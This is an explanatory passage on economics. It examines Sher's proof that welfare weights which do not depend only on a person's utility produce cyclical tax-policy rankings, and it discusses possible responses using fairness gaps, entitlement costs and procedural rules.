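Under P1, members of A do not work and pay nothing. Members of B earn 1, pay a lump sum of 0.5 and keep 0.5, which just makes up for their effort. P4 reverses the roles of the two groups. P2 differs from P1 in that 0.1 of tax moves from each member of B to a member of A, and P3 differs from P4 in the same way. (The figures leave out savings, so someone with no earnings can still pay 0.1.)

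Every policy raises 0.5 from each pair of people, or 0.25 per person. Sher's 2023 preprint gives the revenue in this example as 1/2 because of an arithmetic error.

Everyone has the same utility under P1 as under P4, but the principles also require a path between them. Sher's path lowers A's marginal rate from 100% to zero while raising B's from zero to 100%, and it adjusts each group's lump sum so that nobody's utility changes. Revenue stays constant if the squares of the two rates add up to 1. For example, when A faces 80% and B faces 60%, members of A earn 0.2 and pay 0.18, members of B earn 0.4 and pay 0.32, and total revenue is still 0.5. Since everyone is indifferent along this path, P1 and P4 are equally good. The same path, with the extra 0.1 of tax on A throughout, connects P2 and P3.

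Libertarian weights treat the move from P1 to P4 as neutral, even though A's tax rises from 0 to 0.5, because the test counts only how a reform changes the tax on the income a person already has. At each step along the path, a member of A gains as much from the lower rate as they lose from the higher lump sum. They pay more in the end because they choose to earn more, and the extra income makes up for both the extra tax and the extra effort.

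### One trip around the circuit

At P1, members of B pay more tax than members of A and so have the higher weight. Moving a little tax from B to A is therefore an improvement, and so is each further small move until P2, where B's weight is still higher (1.4 against 1.1). So P2 is better than P1.

P3 is as good as P2. At P3, however, members of A pay more tax and have the higher weight, so moving tax back from A to B is an improvement all the way to P4. P4 is therefore better than P3, and it is also as good as the starting point, P1.

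From P1 to P2, the gap between the two weights shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 and averages 0.4, so moving 0.1 of tax produces a weighted gain of 0.04 for each pair of people, or 0.02 per head. From P3 to P4, the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.5 and averages 0.6, which gives 0.03 per head. The two neutral moves add nothing. One circuit therefore yields a total gain of 0.05 per head, and a second would yield another 0.05, although everyone ends each circuit with the income, tax and utility they had at the start.

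Doubling every weight would double these gains, but the cycle depends only on their signs, which do not change with the scale of the weights.

The ends of the path pose a technical problem because Sher's definitions require everyone to earn something, and nobody does at a rate of 100%. Sher avoids this in the *Online Appendix for "Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies"*, which accompanies the 2024 article, by using rates of about 58% and 82%. One group then pays 1/3 per head and the other 1/6, and the groups switch positions along the path, so the cycle has the same form. The appendix also gives the correct revenue of 1/4.

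All four policies are wasteful. If both groups faced a marginal rate of zero and everyone paid a lump sum of 0.25, revenue would be the same and everyone would have a utility of 0.25. Sher acknowledges that tax design is uninteresting when the government can set a separate tax for each person, because lump sums are then sufficient. A government would have no reason to adopt any of the four policies, but the comparisons between them still contradict each other.

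### Which comparison to give up

As Sher points out, anyone with a coherent ranking of tax policies must disagree with such weights somewhere. Where they disagree depends on their values.

A welfarist who gives priority to the worse off ranks P1 and P4 together at the top, because utilities of 0 and 0 are better than −0.1 and 0.1, and therefore rejects the claim that P2 is better than P1.

A libertarian might instead think that taxing people is bad in itself, and worse the more the state takes from any one person, and so want to minimise the sum of squared taxes. For one member of each group, the sum is 0.25 under P1 and P4, 0.17 under P2 and 0.37 under P3. Like the weights, this ranking places P2 above P1, P4 above P3, and P1 equal to P4. But it places P2 well above P3, although everyone is indifferent between them.

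The libertarian ranking is transitive and probably expresses the concern behind the weights better than the weights do. But it violates Pareto indifference, and no system of positive welfare weights can represent it. Sher proves that no such system can represent any objective that changes along a path on which everyone is indifferent.

Leaving some pairs of policies unranked would not resolve the contradiction. The weights imply a judgement on each of the four comparisons, and no transitive ranking, even an incomplete one, can include all four.

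### Why the total depends on the path

The cycle arises because a change in utility and its later reversal receive different weights. Between P1 and P2, a member of A loses 0.1 of utility while earning nothing, at an average weight of 1.05. Between P3 and P4, the same person regains 0.1 while earning 1, at an average weight of 1.55. The loss counts as 0.105 and the gain as 0.155, so the person appears to be 0.05 better off. A member of B gains 0.1 at an average weight of 1.45 and later loses it at 0.95, which also counts as a net gain of 0.05.

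This case has the same structure as the impossible map. Let distance north be a person's utility and distance east be their income. The weights treat earning more at the same utility as neutral, so the ground is level going east. The slope going north is the person's weight. If that weight depends on income, the northward slope changes as one moves east, and no hill can have slopes like these.

A little calculus makes the argument general. Write each person's weight as g(u, z), a function of utility u and income z. By the envelope theorem, a small reform changes a person's utility by the amount by which it cuts the tax on their current income. The weighted total for a small reform is therefore

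dW = g₁(u₁, z₁)du₁ + g₂(u₂, z₂)du₂ + …

It contains no separate term for a change in income. If a function W had these slopes, its derivative with respect to each person's utility would be g, and its derivative with respect to their income z would be zero. W would then not depend on z, so g could not depend on z either. The weights can therefore come from such a function only if ∂g/∂z = 0 for every person, with utility held fixed. This condition fails in the example, because g at a given utility depends on the tax, and the tax that leaves a person at that utility depends on how much they earn.

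Only the ratios of weights matter, so everyone's weight can be multiplied by a common factor that varies from policy to policy, but this cannot repair the slopes. If A's income changes at a fixed utility while a third person's situation stays the same, A's weight changes relative to the third person's. A common factor cannot undo that change because it multiplies both weights equally.

### Structurally utilitarian weights

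Sher calls weights structurally utilitarian if a person's weight stays the same whenever that person's utility stays the same. This condition applies to each person separately, across different policies, and doesn't restrict how different people's weights are related.

The condition therefore allows many weights that a classical utilitarian would reject. A person's weight can fall faster than their marginal utility as they become better off, as it does under the priority view. The weight can also depend on facts that no tax policy changes, such as whether illness or gambling made the person poor, as long as it otherwise depends only on their utility.

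What the condition excludes is a weight that changes with a person's tax, income or consumption when the person is neither better nor worse off. Libertarian weights fail for this reason, and so do weights that combine after-tax income with taxes paid, like the ones Saez and Stantcheva estimated from their survey. Their counterfactual weights also fail. Someone who would have worked without taxes loses all their weight by staying at home, even if working would leave them exactly as well off. (These weights jump, so they fall outside Sher's smooth model.)

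Equality of opportunity is a less clear case. Local judgements that give a fixed extra weight to people from poor families can be extended to a global ranking. But Saez and Stantcheva also let the weight depend on how a person's income ranks among people from similar backgrounds, and Sher's basic model does not cover weights that depend on other people's incomes.

### Sher's theorems

The 2024 article contains three theorems. Theorem 1 says that weights are structurally utilitarian if and only if they come from a social welfare function of the form

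W = F₁(u₁) + F₂(u₂) + …

in which each Fᵢ is increasing and may differ from person to person. If the weights satisfy the condition, it is easy to find this function by adding up a person's weight as their utility rises. For example, if the weight is 1/u when u measures utility in money, adding it up gives the logarithm of u. A structurally utilitarian adviser can therefore start from the weights or from the function and will recommend the same reforms.

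Theorem 2 covers all other weights when the government can tax each person separately. In that case there are always four policies that raise the same revenue and form a cycle like the one from P1 to P4. The proof generalises the example:

1. If the weights are not structurally utilitarian, a government can change the marginal rates of some group S, and compensate its members with lump sums, so that their total weight rises while their utility stays the same.
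2. The weight of another group, O, has not changed. So there is a small transfer from S to O that is an improvement before the change in S's marginal rates and a mistake after it.
3. Making the transfer, changing the rates, reversing the transfer and changing the rates back leads round a cycle. The two transfers are improvements and the two changes of rates are neutral.
4. To keep revenue constant, the government changes the marginal rates of a third group and again compensates its members. This alters how much they earn and pay but not how well off they are.

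Theorem 3 addresses the possible objection that no real government sets a separate tax for each person. It assumes that everyone faces the same tax schedule, that people differ only in an ability the tax office cannot observe, and that more able people earn more. If the weights are not structurally utilitarian, there are again four policies with equal revenue that form a cycle.

This proof is harder because a change to a common tax schedule generally helps some people and harms others. Sher therefore looks for reforms whose weighted gains and losses cancel. One reform raises marginal rates in one income band, which leads people there to earn less, and adjusts other taxes so that the weighted gains and losses cancel at every step. Another raises the tax on people in that band and cuts it for people with lower incomes, with weighted gains and losses that cancel at the starting policy.

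As the government carries out the first of these reforms, the weights in the band change because people's utilities and incomes change. Sher shows that the effects of the utility changes cancel out, so what remains depends only on how the weights vary with income at a fixed utility. If they do vary, shifting tax onto the band is an improvement on one side of the starting policy and a mistake on the other, which is enough to create a cycle. Small adjustments to the tax on the lowest earners keep revenue constant.

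In one respect, Sher's result is stronger than Fleurbaey and Maniquet's informal argument for social welfare functions. Weights that are not structurally utilitarian conflict with every social welfare function, including those that violate the Pareto principle.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems rest on three main assumptions. The first is that utility is quasilinear, meaning it depends on consumption minus a money cost of effort. Under this assumption, a lump sum does not change how much people work, and a person's marginal utility changes only when their utility changes.

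Sher relaxes this assumption in the appendix, extending Theorems 1 and 3 to more general preferences with a slight change to the condition. A person's weight divided by their marginal utility of consumption must now stay the same whenever their utility does. Ordinary utilitarian weights could violate the original condition, because under general preferences marginal utility can change when utility does not.

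The second assumption is that weights, costs of effort and taxes change smoothly, with no jumps or kinks. Several of Saez and Stantcheva's weights jump, but this is a weak defence of them, because smooth weights can approximate them as closely as one likes and are inconsistent if they vary with income at a fixed utility.

The third assumption, that each person's weight depends only on their own situation, is more restrictive. It explains why the function in Theorem 1 is a sum. An adviser could instead weight people by their rank in the distribution of utility, giving the highest weight to the worst off and progressively lower weights to those better off. These weights depend on other people's situations but can still come from a consistent objective, the sum of utilities each multiplied by a fixed weight for its rank. Theorem 1 therefore does not describe every consistent way to weight people.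 Dropping the third assumption does not make libertarian weights consistent, however, because they are inconsistent even when they depend only on each person's own situation.

### Why fixed incomes remove the problem

The libertarian weights are harmless in the earlier example, where incomes are fixed at 20 and 80. If a person's income cannot change, only the tax can make them better or worse off. The same utility then means the same tax and the same consumption, and so the same weight. With fixed incomes, therefore, any weights that depend only on a person's own situation satisfy Sher's condition.

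The economist in that example used a new welfare function after every reform. When each person's weight equals the tax they pay, all those functions turn out to share their slopes, at the policy where each applies, with a single global objective:

W = −(T₁² + T₂²)/2

Here T₁ and T₂ are the two tax bills. Taxes of 4 and 16 score −136, taxes of 20 and 0 score −200, and taxes of 10 each score −100, the highest possible if the state must raise 20. The small steps led to equal taxes because each step raised this score.

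The same formula is no longer equivalent to the weights once people can choose how much to earn, because the tax a person pays can then change while their utility does not. Such a change affects the formula's value but not the result of the welfare-weight test. This is why the libertarian who minimises squared taxes preferred P2 to P3.

### Why poverty weights have it

Poverty weights cannot be extended to a global ranking because they depend on consumption and ignore the effort behind it. This is true even though they look closer to utilitarian weights, since they favour people who have little.

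Suppose that effort again lowers utility by z²/2 and that the poverty line is a consumption of 0.3. A person who earns 0.2 and consumes 0.12 is poor and has a utility of 0.1. If the same person earned 1 and consumed 0.6, they would be well above the poverty line, but their utility would still be 0.1 because the extra effort would exactly offset the extra consumption.

Let the weight be 3 at a consumption of 0.12, 2 at 0.2 and 1 above the line. A neighbour consumes 0.2, so their weight is 2. While the first person works little, their weight is 3, so moving a small amount of money to them from the neighbour is an improvement. The government then changes the first person's tax so that they work more and are exactly as well off, which is neutral. Their consumption is now above the line and their weight is 1, so moving the money back to the neighbour is also an improvement. Returning the first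 person to shorter hours at the same utility is neutral and completes the cycle. Revenue varies between these policies, but adjusting a third group's taxes can offset the difference.

Sher proves a version of this (Proposition 5) in which everyone faces the same tax schedule. The weights fall smoothly until consumption reaches the poverty line and then stay at a small positive value, whereas Saez and Stantcheva's drop to zero at the line. Small changes around an existing tax are enough to produce the cycle, so no jump from 0.2 to 1 is needed.

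An adviser could avoid the inconsistency by drawing the poverty line at a level of utility, meaning consumption minus the disutility of effort. The exhausted worker who consumes 0.6 and the person who consumes 0.12 would then count as equally poor. Some people would welcome this, but it isn't what governments usually mean by poverty, and a statistical office would find utility much harder to measure than consumption.

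### Scitovsky's reversal

Scitovsky had found a similar problem in 1941, when he showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the Kaldor-Hicks test.

Ann and Ben have the same tastes as before. A fish is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and a loaf is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben. The community has two fish and one loaf, and a policy change would replace one of the fish with a second loaf.

| State | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
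|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 fish | 1 fish, 1 loaf | 3 | 4 |
| After | 1 fish, 1 loaf | 1 loaf | 4 | 3 |

Ann gains from the change and Ben loses. After it, Ann could give Ben half a loaf. She would then have a utility of 3.5 and he would have 4.5, so both would be better off than before the change, and it therefore passes the test.

Suppose the government has made the change without compensation and considers undoing it. This time Ben gains and Ann loses. Once the original goods are back, Ben could give Ann half a fish, leaving her with 4.5 and him with 3.5. Both would be better off than they are now, so the reversal passes too.

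The test compares what people have in one state with what they could have after a transfer in the other. Each state has more of the good that its loser values highly, so a small transfer seems enough to compensate the loser in whichever state the government is considering.

Scitovsky's cycle arises from the compensation test, which ignores who ends up with what, whereas Sher's arises from welfare weights, which are designed to take distribution into account. But both methods judge each change by a standard that depends on the policies being compared, and neither guarantees that the resulting judgements form a consistent ranking.

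Scitovsky proposed a stricter rule, which approves a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. This prevents two policies from each being judged better than the other, but the economist William Gorman showed in 1955 that longer cycles can still occur.

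## What follows for advice that maximises only a local objective?

An economist can accept Sher's theorem and still use welfare weights to judge small changes to the current tax, without claiming to rank taxes that differ greatly.

### Using the weights only at today's policy

An economist advising on this year's budget has to know how much a dollar to each person counts under this year's tax, but not how much it would count under a tax that no party proposes. A single set of weights also cannot produce a cycle, because the sum of utilities, each multiplied by its fixed weight, is a global objective.

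In the 2021 preprint, Sher gives two replies. First, if today's tax fails the test, the economist will want to find one that passes, which requires weights at other policies. Second, the method is meant to explain why one person's dollar counts for more than another's, and without an explanation the economist can offer the minister only unexplained numbers. An explanation such as "this person has paid more tax" applies to every policy, so an economist who has one already has weights at every policy.

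Staying close to today's tax makes the problem smaller but does not remove it, because Sher's proof produces cycles among policies that are as close together as one likes. On the impossible map, walking round a square with sides of one kilometre gains a metre of height, while walking round one with sides of 100 metres gains only a centimetre. An economist who recommends one modest reform and then stops is therefore unlikely to run into a serious contradiction.

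Governments keep revising taxes, however, and the contradictions can accumulate. In the cycle of four policies, under the libertarian weights (1 plus the tax a person pays), the transfers of tax that lead from P1 to P2 and from P3 to P4 have a net gain, and the two changes in marginal rates have no net gain or loss. Suppose each transfer costs every person 0.01 in administration, which the government collects as extra tax, and changing the rates costs nothing. For each pair of people, the weighted gain is 0.04 from the first transfer and 0.06 from the second, while the administration counts as a loss of about 0.025 each time. Both transfers therefore still pass the test at every small step.

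Everyone ends the circuit with the same marginal rate and the same income as at the start, but pays 0.02 more in tax and so is worse off. The government could repeat the circuit a dozen times before any step failed the test. No small reform that harms everyone can pass the test, but a series of small reforms that each pass it can together harm everyone.

### People with inconsistent values

A defender might say that the weights are inconsistent because people's values are. Sher agrees that a consistent ranking of all tax policies is a lot to expect of anyone. But a method of representing people's values should not require those values to be inconsistent, because it will then misrepresent anyone who has a consistent view that is not structurally utilitarian.

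Suppose a survey respondent thinks that taxing people breaches their entitlements, and measures the wrong of taking t from someone as t + t²/2. Taking the next dollar from that person then adds 1 + t to the wrong. If a researcher asks who most deserves a small tax break, the respondent's answers will fit the libertarian weights exactly. The researcher will then infer from those weights that the respondent considers P2 and P3 equally good. But the respondent thinks P3 is worse, because the average wrong per person is 0.3425 under P3 and 0.2925 under P2.

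The respondent has not contradicted themselves. The researcher wrongly assumed that the value of a small tax break also determines how to judge a change in tax rates that leads people to earn more and pay more tax.

This defence works better for explaining policy than for advising on it. Saez and Stantcheva allow for both uses of the weights. If a legislature's choices really do cycle, a model with cycles may describe them well, although the researcher would still have to show that the two kinds of cycle are alike. An adviser is in a different position, because people who discover a contradiction in their own views often want to change one of them, and they can do so only if somebody points it out.

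### Leaving some policies unranked

Allowing gaps in the ranking does not by itself remove the contradictions, because Sher's theorem already allows for gaps. To avoid the contradictions, the adviser would have to leave unranked a pair that the weights do rank.

The natural candidates are pairs of policies linked by a series of changes whose gains and losses balance at every step. The adviser could infer nothing from such changes, whereas Sher infers that the two policies are equally good.

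This does not help, because the cycle can consist entirely of improvements. Suppose the government charges everyone 0.01 during each of the two transfers and refunds it during the change of rates that follows. The transfers still pass the test, as they did with the administrative cost. Everyone now gains from the changes of rates, so those pass too, and the last one leads back to P1. The charge raises revenue slightly at two of the four policies. The government could avoid this increase by raising a marginal rate instead, since a higher marginal rate can leave everyone worse off at the same revenue.

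### What a small improvement means

A more radical defence is to reject both principles that link small steps to distant policies, so that no conclusion follows about where a series of small improvements leads.

Such a verdict is hard to interpret. A utilitarian uses the test to look for the highest total utility, but with other weights there may be no total to measure. Sher compares this to changing the conditions for solving a problem without changing the problem. He asks why the fact that a tax maximises a welfare function built from its own weights should count in its favour.

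One answer is that a tax that passes the test, which Saez and Stantcheva call optimal, is stable in the sense that nobody has a winning complaint against it. In the world of the four policies, suppose that everyone faces a marginal rate of zero and pays a lump sum of 0.25. Everyone then has a weight of 1.25, and no small reform has a weighted gain, despite the cycle elsewhere. But a government whose tax fails the test learns only that somebody has a winning complaint, not that answering it would lead to a better tax. If several taxes are stable, the test also gives no reason to prefer one of them.

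Another answer is that a higher weight represents a stronger claim. If B has paid more tax than A, the government has a reason to give B the next tax cut, much as a promise gives it a reason to act. Such reasons can change as circumstances do without contradiction. But a defender who gives this answer is now using the weights to describe what the government owes people rather than which tax is better.

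### Putting the good before the right

Sher says in the 2021 preprint that advice perhaps ought to follow a set of principles, because the right may be separate from the good in a way that means advice is not a matter of maximising an objective. His argument does rule out a system that "puts the good before the right" and tells people to maximise a local objective that cannot be coherently extended to a global one.

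An adviser who puts the good first recommends a reform because it makes things better. If a series of such recommendations leads back to its starting point, at least one of the judgements behind them is false, provided that "better than" is transitive. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, doubt that it always is. Even if they are right, the government that charged everyone 0.02 still ended up where it began. An adviser who starts from the right may never have said that any of the reforms made things better, so returning to the starting point does not show that the advice rests on a false judgement.

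Generalized weights are vulnerable because they mix the two approaches. The libertarian weights are based on an idea about what people are entitled to keep. That idea is used to set the value of a dollar, and the recommended policy is whichever adds the most value. Because a concern about the right now serves as a measure of the good, it has to meet the standards of consistency that apply to the good.

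The 2023 version of the paper omits the remark. Sher instead mentions "more thoroughly procedural approaches", which use neither a social objective nor a local one. The second condition matters because a council with elaborate hearings and votes would still have a local objective if it chose among reforms by adding up weighted gains, and the theorem would still apply to it. Neither version works out what a fully procedural approach would recommend.

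### Objectives with fixed characteristics

Advisers who want to keep values beyond the sum of utilities can avoid the inconsistency in three ways. The most conservative is to use a generalized utilitarian objective, in which the value of a person's utility may depend on characteristics that taxes cannot change.

In *Fair Earnings Tax Reforms*, Ooghe, Schokkaert and Serruys (2023) develop an objective of this type. They cite Sher's result and acknowledge that choosing weights directly is more flexible, but they accept less flexibility to get a transitive ranking. A later version of their paper appeared in a journal as *Fairness Gaps for Earnings Tax Design* (2025).

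One social objective compares what each person has now with what they would have in a fair society. It measures both as money-metric utility, calculated at the person's own wage. The person's fairness gap is m − m*, where m is their actual money-metric utility and m* is their money-metric utility in the fair society. The gap is negative if society treats the person worse than fairly. Social welfare is the average of φ(m − m*) across people. The function φ is increasing and concave, so a gain of a given size counts for more if it goes to someone with a lower gap.

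Suppose again that two people have fixed incomes of 20 and 80 and pay taxes of 4 and 16. Because incomes are fixed, m is minus the tax.

| Fair taxes | Fair positions (m*) | Fairness gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | −10 and −10 | 6 and −6 |
| −5 and 25 | 5 and −25 | −9 and 9 |
| −20 and 40 | 20 and −40 | −24 and 24 |

The richer person has the complaint if an equal charge is fair, and the poorer person has it if fairness requires equal incomes after tax. The middle row is a compromise between these views. The fair positions depend on people's skills and tastes and on how much revenue the state needs. The tax changes none of these, so a person's weight changes only if their utility does.

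Earlier theories of fairness often led to absolute priority for the worst-off person. Ooghe and colleagues avoid this by weakening the principle that favours transfers to people who are worse off. They apply it only when the allocations before and after the transfer are both Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

They illustrate the method with data on Belgian singles without children and four hypothetical reforms that leave the budget unchanged. If society wants little compensation for differences in skill, the existing system treats the best-paid workers most unfairly, and cutting their taxes reduces unfair inequality. If society wants a lot of compensation, the result depends on why people are out of work. If they have all chosen not to work, low-paid workers have the strongest complaint. If some cannot find a job, the unemployed have the strongest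 complaint across a wide range of ethical views, and raising their benefits improves welfare most. They conclude that the most important ethical choice in the evaluation is how much to compensate for differences in skill, and the most important factual choice is how to treat involuntary unemployment.

An objective like this can therefore accommodate many views about fairness. But it counts the tax a person pays only through its effect on that person's utility, so it cannot represent the view that taking people's income is bad in itself.

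### Counting breaches of entitlement

For that view, Sher sketches an objective that counts the breaches directly. Let s(t) be the moral cost of taking t from a person. The government minimises the average of s(t), subject to raising enough revenue. The table uses the survey respondent's cost function, s(t) = t + t²/2, and compares the result with fairness gaps, assuming the fair policy is a lump sum of 0.25 for everyone and no marginal tax.

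| Policy | Taxes on A and B | Fairness gaps of A and B | Average entitlement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 and 0.5 | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.3125 |
| P2 | 0.1 and 0.4 | −0.35 and −0.15 | 0.2925 |
| P3 | 0.6 and −0.1 | −0.35 and −0.15 | 0.3425 |
| P4 | 0.5 and 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.3125 |

Both methods give a consistent ranking, but the rankings differ. P1 and P4 tie for first on fairness gaps, and P2 and P3 tie for last. P2 is best on entitlement cost, P1 and P4 tie for second, and P3 is worst. Under P1, members of A pay nothing but are as badly off as members of B, who pay 0.5. The fairness gaps treat these two situations alike, but a libertarian who objects to the taking of income will think they are different.

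Like the ranking by squared taxes, the entitlement objective gives the same results as the libertarian weights for the two transfers but ranks P2 above P3, because it also includes the extra tax people pay when they earn more.

An objective that only minimises breaches can rank a wasteful tax equally with an efficient one, because it doesn't count the waste. If everyone pays 0.25, the average cost is 0.28125, the lowest possible at this revenue, whether the government uses a lump-sum tax or a marginal rate of 50%. The lump-sum tax leaves each person with a utility of 0.25. Under the 50% rate, people earn 0.5, pay 0.25 and have a utility of only 0.125.

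Sher therefore suggests a mixed objective, in which average utility has a weight of α and average entitlement cost a weight of 1 − α. A small reform is an improvement if the sum of

αgΔT + (1 − α)s′(t)(ΔT + T′Δz)

over all people is negative. Here g is a person's marginal utility, ΔT is the change in the tax on their current income, T′ is their marginal tax rate and Δz is the change in their earnings. (The 2021 preprint prints minus signs before the entitlement terms, which would reward breaches.) No system of welfare weights can reproduce this test. The change in earnings depends partly on how steeply a person's marginal rate rises with income, so two people with the same income and consumption may respond differently to the same reform.

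Any positive α favours the lump sum over the wasteful tax, but the mixed objective can still conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose the government changes P3 by cutting B's marginal rate from 100% to 90% and sharing the gain equally at the same revenue. Everyone is then 0.0475 better off than under P2, while the average entitlement cost is 0.0345 higher. If α is less than about 0.42, the mixed objective ranks P2 above this tax, even though everyone prefers the tax.

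Sher accepts such conflicts as part of taking rights seriously. He adds that economists who find them unacceptable are doing moral philosophy and must defend their position philosophically. That is fair, but supporters of the mixed objective must do the same. They have to explain how much everyone should lose to make breaches smaller, and choosing α only stipulates an answer.

Nozick would object to deriving policy advice by maximising any objective, as he objected to a "utilitarianism of rights". If entitlements are side constraints, the adviser needs rules about what the government may do rather than another total to maximise.

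### Rules about reforms

An adviser who works only from principles might propose that a reform is permissible if nobody loses by it, or if it only moves tax from people who pay more to people who pay less. This rule contains no weights and does not rank policies.

Advice that maximises only a local objective can still lead the council in a circle through the same four policies. Moving from P1 to P2 shifts some tax from members of B, who pay 0.5, to members of A, who pay nothing. Moving from P2 to P3 makes nobody worse off. Moving from P3 to P4 shifts tax from A, who now pay more, to B. Moving from P4 back to P1 makes nobody worse off. The advice therefore allows the council to make every move, which returns it to where it started.

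That is consistent, because an act can be permissible without being an improvement. I may lend my neighbour a ladder today and ask for it back tomorrow without either act being wrong. Similarly, the council has wasted its time but wronged nobody at any stage, at least if the rule is a good one.

Suppose instead that the council had a duty to adopt every reform of this kind that a resident proposed. Residents could then send it round the circle forever, and it would never reach a policy at which it had met all its duties. An adviser should not recommend such a set of duties, even though nobody has claimed that one tax is better than another.

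Many principles cannot produce circles because they apply to policies, not to changes between them. For example, a ban on taxing people by religion divides policies into permitted and forbidden ones, but it does not require the government to move from one permitted tax to another.

A government can also evade rules about changes by splitting a reform into parts. The council is not allowed to go directly from P1 to P3, since members of A would lose and the reform would do more than move tax to people who pay less. But it is allowed to go to P2 first and then to P3. Courts in the United States deal with a similar trick by taxpayers under the step transaction doctrine, which lets them treat a series of connected steps as a single transaction.

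An adviser could apply the same idea to governments and judge a planned series of reforms as a whole. A circuit that costs nothing is then harmless because it changes nothing overall. A circuit that leaves everyone 0.02 poorer is impermissible, because everyone loses and nobody's tax falls. Economists who use welfare weights could adopt this precaution too, but they would have to set their weights aside after using them to approve or accept every step.

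### Order, agendas and the cost of reform

Under a rule of permission, the result can depend on who makes the proposals. Starting from P1, a chair who favours B can propose P2 and then close the meeting, leaving members of B better off by 0.1 and members of A worse off by 0.1. The council may not then return directly to P1, because that would move tax from people who pay less to people who pay more. A chair who favours A can keep the meeting open and lead the council through P3 to P4, where members of A have recovered their loss.

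Arrow wanted the final choice not to depend on the path, and anyone who thinks the council is trying to find the best tax will see path dependence as a defect. An adviser who works from principles cares more about how the chair got the power to set the agenda. The losing side has good reason to complain if the same people always decide what comes to a vote, but may have none if the residents take turns proposing reforms and anyone can move an amendment. A procedural approach therefore needs rules about who may make proposals and when the council may reopen a decision, as well as rules about the reforms themselves.

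Repeated reform is also costly, including to the people Feldstein worried about, who have relied on existing law. If changing everyone's tax rates costs even a little, somebody loses from the move from P2 to P3 unless it also brings a benefit that covers the cost. The rule then forbids the move, and the circle cannot start again. A waiting period between reforms would have a similar effect. But both measures protect whatever tax is in place, so members of A could be stuck with P2 because their opponents proposed first.

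Another gap in the rule is that it permits but does not require the council to replace any of the four policies with a lump sum of 0.25 and no marginal tax, which would make everyone better off. The adviser could add a duty to adopt any reform that benefits everyone and breaches no one's rights. Applying this duty requires judging what is better for each person, but it doesn't require a complete ranking of taxes or a comparison of one person's gain with another's loss.

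With that addition, the council leaves the circle as soon as someone proposes the lump sum. No further change that raises the same revenue is then permissible, because everyone pays the same amount and any alternative would leave somebody worse off. Real governments rarely find a reform that benefits everyone, so they would have to rely more on their rules about agendas and reopening decisions.
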